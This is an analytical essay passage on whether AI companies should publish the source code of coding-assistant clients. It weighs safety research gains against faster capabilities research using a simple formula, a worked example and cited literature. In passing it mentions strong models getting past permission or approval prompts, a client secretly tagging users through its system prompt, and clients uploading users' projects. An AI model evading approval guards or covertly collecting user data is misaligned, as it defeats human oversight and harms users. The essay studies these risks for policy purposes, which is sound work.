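Researchers can answer some safety questions only by reading the source code, such as whether a permission rule has an undocumented exception. A company could let selected researchers read the code without publishing it. It could also give defenders access before everyone else, which is one form of differential access. For example, security firms might get the permission code for a new version a month before its release, so they have time to report flaws before attackers can study it.

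The best-known case for such alternatives concerns models. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that some future models will be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first. They suggest that developers instead release models in stages or give researchers and auditors the kind of access they need. Their reasons apply unevenly to clients:

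| Reason not to publish a model | Does it apply to a client? |
| --- | --- |
| Users can disable its safeguards | Partly. They can remove guards in the client, but not the model's safety training or the checks on the provider's servers |
| Users can train it to do new dangerous things | No. A client has no weights to train |
| Attackers learn about flaws they couldn't easily have found | Partly. Source code makes flaws easier to find, but people also find them without it |
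| Flaws are expensive to study and hard to fix | Mostly not. Developers can usually fix a flaw in a client as they would in other software |
| Fixes may not reach everyone | Yes. Microsoft, for example, has to copy Anthropic's sandbox fixes into its own fork |
| The developer can't undo the release | Yes, although a published client does less damage than a dangerous model |

Seger and colleagues also say that for traditional software, openness helps defenders more than attackers. A client is much closer to traditional software than to a model, so their argument gives fairly weak support for keeping a client closed. Their recommendation that developers and others set standards for releasing individual components applies better to clients. A company could decide separately whether to release its sandbox, its permission rules and the code that manages long conversations.

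Vetted researchers could see material that even a full public release would leave out, such as engineers' internal discussions and unfinished features. Competitors would learn almost nothing unless someone leaked the code. But far fewer people would look for flaws, and other researchers couldn't check the findings without access of their own. The company might also restrict what the researchers publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what it may redact and letting an outside body choose the researchers.

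### Who decides what outsiders can examine?

A company that releases only part of its client can choose the parts that make it look good, and readers may mistake a small release for a complete one. Agent Safehouse's *GitHub Copilot CLI* (2026) lists that client as source-available, with its code visible on GitHub, but notes that the repository contains only a readme, a licence, a changelog and an installation script.

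Claude Code's history supports the objection. Anthropic's sandbox had been public for more than five months when the client began secretly marking users who appeared to be in China. The published code didn't help anyone find the marker because it was in the system prompt. The published code also didn't contain the faulty check that Adversa found in the permission rules. Of the three problems, only the network bug was in code that Anthropic had chosen to publish. Similarly, if xAI and Z.ai had published only a sandbox, it would not have helped their customers discover that the clients were uploading whole projects.

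Supporters of partial release can reply that it provides most of the safety benefit with fewer drawbacks. This argument is more convincing for catastrophic risk than for privacy. Sandboxes and realistic tests probably matter most for containing a dangerous model, and researchers can already study both without a complete client. They can also turn the permission prompts back on in a closed client and see whether a strong model gets past them, though working out why a guard failed is harder without the source code.

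Withholding the full client may prevent only a small gain in capabilities, however, since the client seems to add little to a strong model's success on short tasks. The best reason to hold something back is that code for managing context or coordinating agents might matter more on projects that last for days.

A company with that worry could keep those parts closed and publish everything that decides whether an action may run and all the code that opens network connections. With that code public, outsiders could have read the check that Adversa found faulty and the upload routines in Grok Build and ZCode. They would still have missed the marker in Claude Code's prompt, unless the company also let an independent reviewer read the unpublished code.

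## Weighing safety gains against faster AI research

Publishing all or part of a client probably speeds up some safety research and some capabilities research. Both effects are small, so the answer to the 2023 question depends on how they compare. One way to compare them, based on the idea of differential progress, is to ask whether more protection will be in place when AI reaches a dangerous level than there would have been without the release. *Differential technology development* likewise proposes reducing risk by changing the relative timing of technologies.

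### When a release helps

Suppose AI becomes dangerous after a fixed amount of further capabilities research, which would take T months if the client stayed closed. If open-sourcing the client speeds up this research by a fraction c (c = 0.01 means 1% faster), the research will take T / (1 + c) months.

Without the release, safety researchers would have produced s units of protection a month, or sT in total. Release speeds up their work by a fraction g but leaves them less time for it:

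(1 + g)s × T / (1 + c) = sT × (1 + g) / (1 + c)

The total amount of safety work done in time rises only if g, the speedup to safety research, is greater than c, the speedup to capabilities research. If safety research runs 2% faster and capabilities research 1% faster, the total rises by about 1%. If the two figures are reversed, it falls by about 1%.

Some protections, such as new laws, take time to develop and don't benefit from better coding tools. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it raises. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly predicts that governments and companies will be better equipped for advanced AI if they have more time.

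Let P be all the protection there would have been without the release, and let w be the share of it that comes from these slower processes. Release speeds up the rest by g, but both parts lose time:

P × [(1 − w)(1 + g) + w] / (1 + c) = P × [1 + (1 − w)g] / (1 + c)

Total protection therefore rises only if

(1 − w)g > c

If half of all protection comes from law, institutions and other sources outside safety research, then safety research has to gain more than twice as much as capabilities research for open-sourcing coding assistants to favor safety. If those sources provide nine-tenths of the protection, safety research has to gain more than ten times as much.

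Nobody has measured w. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a loosely similar number in a model of how fast AI companies should move. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power because it comes from, for example, studying models already in use. This assumption makes w = 0.5 a reasonable value to try, but it isn't evidence that the value is right. Waiting can also do harm, which would lower the effective w. Forethought mentions propaganda and a higher risk from biological weapons as possible effects of widespread AI.

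Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes almost the same comparison in words. For a tool that might speed up AI in general, it weighs the benefit of having the tool earlier against the improvement in "background variables" that a delay would bring. Forethought expects the earlier benefit to be larger in some circumstances, whatever one thinks of shorter timelines.

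### Why safety research might gain more, or less

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, gave reasons on both sides. Safety researchers already share much of their work, so they may gain less from further openness than capabilities researchers do, which would put g below c. But outsiders may be especially useful to safety. Developers get more objective feedback about what an AI can do than about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outsiders may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about improving one company's product.

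The reason for a lower g applies weakly to coding clients, because safety researchers can publish their own papers but not the permission code of somebody else's closed client. The argument about self-deception applies better. An engineer who built an approval system has seen it work many times and may not think to check what happens when a command ends in `-delete`.

Bostrom also thought more openness would have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development. Open-sourcing a single client is a small part of the openness he discussed, so both c and g should be smaller still.

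### A worked example

Every input below is an assumption, chosen to be plausible enough to show how the calculation works.

| Input | Assumed value |
| --- | --- |
| Share of capabilities research time spent coding | 40% |
| Gain in coding speed from the published client | 5% |
| Share of frontier research that lacked an equally good client | 10% |
| Share of protection from slower processes (w) | 50% |
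| Share of safety research that uses the source | 5% |
| Gain to that safety research | 10% or 5% |

When coding takes up 40% of research time, a 5% gain in coding speed makes the research 1.94% faster overall. Only a tenth of frontier research gets this benefit, so c is 0.194%. Since w is 0.5, g has to exceed about 0.39%.

If the safety researchers who use the source work 10% faster, g is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, and release raises total protection by about 0.06%. If they work only 5% faster, g is 0.25%, and release lowers total protection by about 0.07%.

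If dangerous AI is two years away, it arrives a day and a half sooner in both cases. In the good case, the world ends up with extra protection equal to what it would otherwise have accumulated in about ten hours. In the bad case, it ends up with about twelve hours' worth less.

### Which inputs decide the answer

The sign depends heavily on w. With c fixed at 0.194%, the table shows how much the safety researchers who use the source would have to gain.

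| w | g must exceed | Gain needed by the 5% who use the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.19% | 3.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.26% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 7.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.78% | 15.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.94% | 39% |

Two people could agree on everything about a coding assistant's client and still disagree about publishing its source, because they differ on how much protection they expect from technical research. Someone who expects research to provide nearly all the protection needs only a small safety gain to favour release, while someone who puts most of their hope in laws and treaties needs a larger gain than reading the source is likely to provide.

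The share of frontier research that lacked an equally good client matters just as much. With w back at 0.5, the safety researchers who use the source need to gain only 1.6% if that share is 2% instead of 10%, and 39% if it is 50%. This share is easier to investigate than w, and the evidence suggests it is low, because companies can already use several open clients and the harness makes little difference to strong models on short tasks.

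A shortage of chips makes AI progress speed up by less than the researchers' 1.94%. If the shortage limits safety research equally, both sides of the condition shrink by about the same proportion and the answer stays the same. But safety research may need fewer chips. With the labour exponents from the earlier example, 0.4 for capabilities and 0.8 for safety, c falls to 0.08% while half of g is 0.10%, so the 5% gain becomes enough for release to help.

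The effects may also last different lengths of time. Forethought warns that market forces can quickly erase the benefit of an early start, and that software built around a particular model may soon become irrelevant. If rivals would have matched the client within six months, its release speeds up research only during those six months, and the average c over two years falls to about 0.05%. Safety researchers might lose their advantage just as fast, but a good test of whether agents evade approval prompts could stay useful longer than the client it was written for.

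So far the calculation leaves out much of the case for release, which is that outsiders will improve the guards themselves. A repaired sandbox protects people even if it doesn't speed up anyone's research. Let d be this direct gain, as a fraction of all protection. For small effects, the condition becomes

(1 − w)g + d > c

Even in the bad case, open-sourcing would still help if better safeguards supplied more than 0.07% of the protection the world needs. That threshold is low, but a fix that protects only customers' files supplies almost none of that protection.

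Because the inputs are so uncertain, one could require a wide margin. *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* adopted this view after the exchange with a critic, concluding that a decision to publish shouldn't depend on a narrow ratio and that release should "overwhelmingly favor" alignment research. This rule protects against optimistic guesses about g, but it also rules out releases that would help a little. Keeping a client closed also does harm if its guards stay weaker as a result.

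### When does publishing help defenders more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse the technology or to help others prevent misuse. They identified several factors that affect the balance. With a coding client, the "offence" side consists of AI researchers who would use it to work faster, most of whom mean no harm, but the same factors still help in estimating c and g.

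Publishing a client's source adds less when people would have learned the same things without it. Rivals can already learn most of how to build a harness from existing open clients, so the capabilities gain, c, is low. Those clients reduce the safety gain, g, by less, because a safety researcher often needs to know about one particular client. For example, a researcher can't find a faulty permission check in Claude Code by reading Codex's source.

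Absorption capacity is the ability to understand and use what has been published. AI companies have more of it than independent safety researchers because they employ many engineers and can run thousands of agents, while an independent researcher may have a laptop and a small grant. But the companies best able to use a published client are also the most likely to have an equally good one already, so publication mainly speeds up skilled companies that do not. AI agents have narrowed the gap in capacity between companies and independent researchers, at least for finding flaws.

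The balance also depends on how many people will work on solutions once the knowledge is public. For a popular client, these could include security firms, corporate customers and academics. Judging by the record, only a small fraction of users contribute, and some makers don't accept outside changes. The assumption that 5% of safety research would use the source may therefore be too high for a client that is one of many, although a well-known product such as Claude Code might attract more.

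Engineers can usually repair a flaw in a guard once they know about it, which is a reason to release the code for the sake of product security. But if a published client helps a company train its next model sooner, nothing outsiders find in the code will restore the lost time, so the effect on AI timelines is a reason against release.

Finally, solutions have to reach the people who need them, and this is much harder in some fields than in others. A client can update itself overnight, so its flaws are much easier to fix than those of a published model or a piece of hardware. Modified copies, such as a version that an AI company runs internally, are harder to reach with fixes.

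Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing a software vulnerability often favours defenders, but they warn against assuming the same of AI research. A client's permission code is ordinary software, so the lesson from computer security applies well to it. Code for coordinating hundreds of research agents is closer to AI research. The five factors therefore give some support to publishing the guards and less to publishing everything else.

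Their framework also raises a problem for the worked example. They set aside the excuse that somebody else would publish the same thing anyway, because they want a rule for the whole field to follow. The example relies on that excuse when it assumes that 90% of frontier research already has an equally good client, since some of those clients are available only because other companies published theirs. If every company reasons this way, they may all publish, with a larger combined effect than any of them estimated.

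The values of c and g are different for a rule that covers the whole field. Suppose that half of frontier research would lack an equally good client if every maker kept its code closed. Then c is 0.97%, and g has to exceed 1.94%. More safety research would also benefit from the rule, because it would otherwise have no open client to study. If a fifth of safety research gained 10%, g would be 2%, just enough for release to help. The decision for the whole field is therefore about as close as the decision for one company, but it matters several times as much.

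### If safety and capabilities work are inseparable

The condition assumes that one can tell safety gains from capability gains, which critics can reasonably doubt for coding clients. GitHub's *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI* (2024) notes that orchestration and safety software "can expand or constrain AI capabilities". Anthropic's sandbox does both, since it restricts an agent and also lets people leave it unattended. If nearly all work on a client is like this, whether it is classified as safety or capability work may depend more on who classifies it than on the client.

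But the condition can be applied without sorting, because one improvement can add to both c and g, and the condition compares the size of each effect. Suppose a better way of running tests speeds up all capabilities research and all safety research by 0.1%. With w at 0.5, this adds 0.05% to the left side of the condition and 0.1% to the right, so the improvement does harm. Unless w is zero, anything that speeds up both kinds of research equally fails the condition. People who think safety and capabilities research are inseparable should therefore be more worried about release, unless the improvement also provides enough direct protection.

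Effects this small are still nearly impossible to measure. Even METR's second trial did not show whether AI tools as a whole saved time, and no affordable trial could detect a difference of 0.1%. Researchers could instead measure bigger parts of the calculation, such as how much time a safety team saves on a real project when it has the client's source code.

### If safety work needs strong models

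The condition also treats a month of safety research as equally valuable whenever it happens, which may be badly wrong. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), safety researchers make only moderate progress until they have the AI system that matters, because they can't test their methods on it before then. Bostrom imagines that they then get a "safety windfall" of weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by perhaps a year of fast progress, before the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

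If this is right, getting there a day sooner costs little, as long as the pause still happens. The condition can allow for it. Let v be the share of all protection that comes from work during a pause of fixed length. Release doesn't shorten the pause, and researchers still work faster during it, so for small effects the condition becomes

(1 − w)g > (1 − v)c

In the bad case from the worked example, release would help if v were above about 36%.

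This is a serious objection to the simple condition, but it supports release only if developers pause. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. His essay also considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, which makes delay look worse than it would if the essay also counted future generations.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) stresses the opposite danger, that faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. Some safety methods work only on AI systems within a certain range of capability, so a method for supervising today's agents might fail on much stronger ones. Any speed-up hurts researchers who need another year with today's models, whatever they might learn later.

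### If the ratio hides the absolute danger

The test doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which is what people care about. The ratio of safety to capabilities research can improve while the world becomes more dangerous. If release doubled the speed of safety research and sped up capabilities research by 40%, it would pass the test with w at 0.5, but it would also make every harmful use of AI arrive sooner. A slightly worse ratio may not matter if there is already far more protection than needed, or so little that disaster is almost certain anyway.

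Gan's model can turn the worked example into a probability. In its main scenario, AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. These judgements come from the AI Futures Project, and other forecasters give much lower figures. In the model, each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. If the bad case's 0.07% loss of protection lasted all 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 75.03%.

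If the catastrophe killed eight billion people, that would amount to about 2.5 million expected deaths, so the effect can be worth caring about even if it is too small to measure.

Gan's model divides the danger into two kinds. State hazard builds up with every month that a risky model is in use, and step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model. Faster progress means fewer months at each level, so it reduces state hazard but does not change step hazard. Gan's scenario splits the danger equally between the two. In the bad case, the shorter exposure would cut total danger by about 0.1%, and the lost protection would raise it by about 0.1%. In this scenario, a release that fails the condition would leave the chance of catastrophe almost unchanged, which the ratio alone does not show.

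This depends on the equal split Gan assumed. If nearly all the danger comes from advancing to stronger AI models, shorter exposure does little to reduce it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same model, says whether delay reduces risk depends on which of delay's effects is larger.

Economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) made a broader case for speed on similar grounds in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argued that speeding up all technology equally makes a catastrophe less likely over the long run, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage and a richer society is willing to give up more for safety. In a later version (2025), they found that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But a coding client helps people who write software much more than people who negotiate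 treaties, so an argument about speeding up everything equally gives limited support for publishing one.

### If one release changes what others do

The calculation leaves out how other companies might respond to a release. Microsoft cited the rapid growth of open-source AI as one reason for publishing Copilot Chat, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Open Sources Copilot Chat for VS Code on GitHub*, so one company's release can make the next more likely. Rivals may also copy a published safeguard, as Hermes did with Codex's automatic review of approvals. These responses add to both g and c, but nobody has estimated how much.

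A release's effect on the gap between AI companies may matter more than its effect on when dangerous AI first arrives. Suppose the leading company is two years from dangerous AI and its nearest rival is two and a half. The leader has its own client and gains nothing from the release, but the release makes the rival's research 1.94% faster. Dangerous AI still arrives on the same day, so c is zero and the condition favours release. However, the rival reaches dangerous AI about 17 days sooner, which cuts the leader's six-month advantage to about five and a half months.

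Bostrom's essay on openness gives the example of a company that needs six months of extra work to make a finished AI controllable. If a less careful rival is less than six months behind, the company may have to choose between skipping some of the work and giving up its lead. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same pressure and shows why each team has reason to skimp on safety to finish first. Bostrom considered this pressure a more important drawback of openness than its effect on how fast AI advances.

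However, more resources for competitors do not always make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which giving every company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of disaster depending on the size of the market. Nobody knows which of these cases applies to the real industry.

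For a single client, a loss of 17 days is also close to the worst case. It assumes a rival near the frontier that has no equally good client and wouldn't build or copy one for two and a half years. If the rival would have had one within six months, the leader loses three or four days.
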